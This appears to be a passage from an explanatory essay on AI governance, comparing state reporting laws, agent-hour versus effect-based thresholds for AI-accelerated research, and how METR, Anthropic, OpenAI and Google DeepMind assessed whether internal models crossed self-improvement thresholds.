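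The remaining gap is information, since officials can't request data about a model they don't know exists. New York's register will identify the companies to ask, but not the models they run internally. Both state laws require summaries instead of the underlying data, and neither provides an independent check. This matters because, according to KSL, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. California protects certain employees who report concerns, but New York's law has no equivalent protection.

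Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of rule. One applies once a company relies on a model for important work, which is close to the actual concern but depends on the company's own reports. The other applies once a model has used a certain total amount of computing power, which is easier to verify but may not correspond to risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limit is a million agent-hours. If the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running in August all used one new model, they would reach the limit in 33 hours, so the rule would have almost no adoption delay. But it would count idle agents, and a model that did the same work with half the computing power would take twice as long to reach the limit.

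### Company thresholds based on effects

Companies have set their own thresholds, which Chan and colleagues compare. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its impact, relative to 2024, equals that of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In the poll mentioned at the start, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to roughly that arrangement. This suggests that the model was at or near the threshold, though 28 people's preferences don't measure impact.

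Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This leaves room for dispute about the baseline and the cause of the speedup. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already faster than in 2018 to 2024, a doubling since then is more than the threshold requires. But METR roughly estimates that AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so a strict reading that counts only AI's contribution would put Anthropic just short of a doubling.

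Ajeya Cotra's personal view was that Anthropic had already crossed the line, which went further than METR's formal finding that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had said in August that its models hadn't.

Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's stock-market listing. One version of the prospectus said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amendment on 10 November said the company had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model hasn't met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because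 the system card assesses a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic relied on expected models, so it didn't have to wait for the effect to appear in current ones. This is a sensible way for a company to apply its own policy, and it makes up for some of the delay. It would be harder to write into law, because outsiders can't check a forecast about models that don't exist yet, and a company could avoid the threshold by forecasting slower progress. A law would need evaluators with access to the same internal data as the forecasters, and a usage threshold that applies regardless of the forecast.
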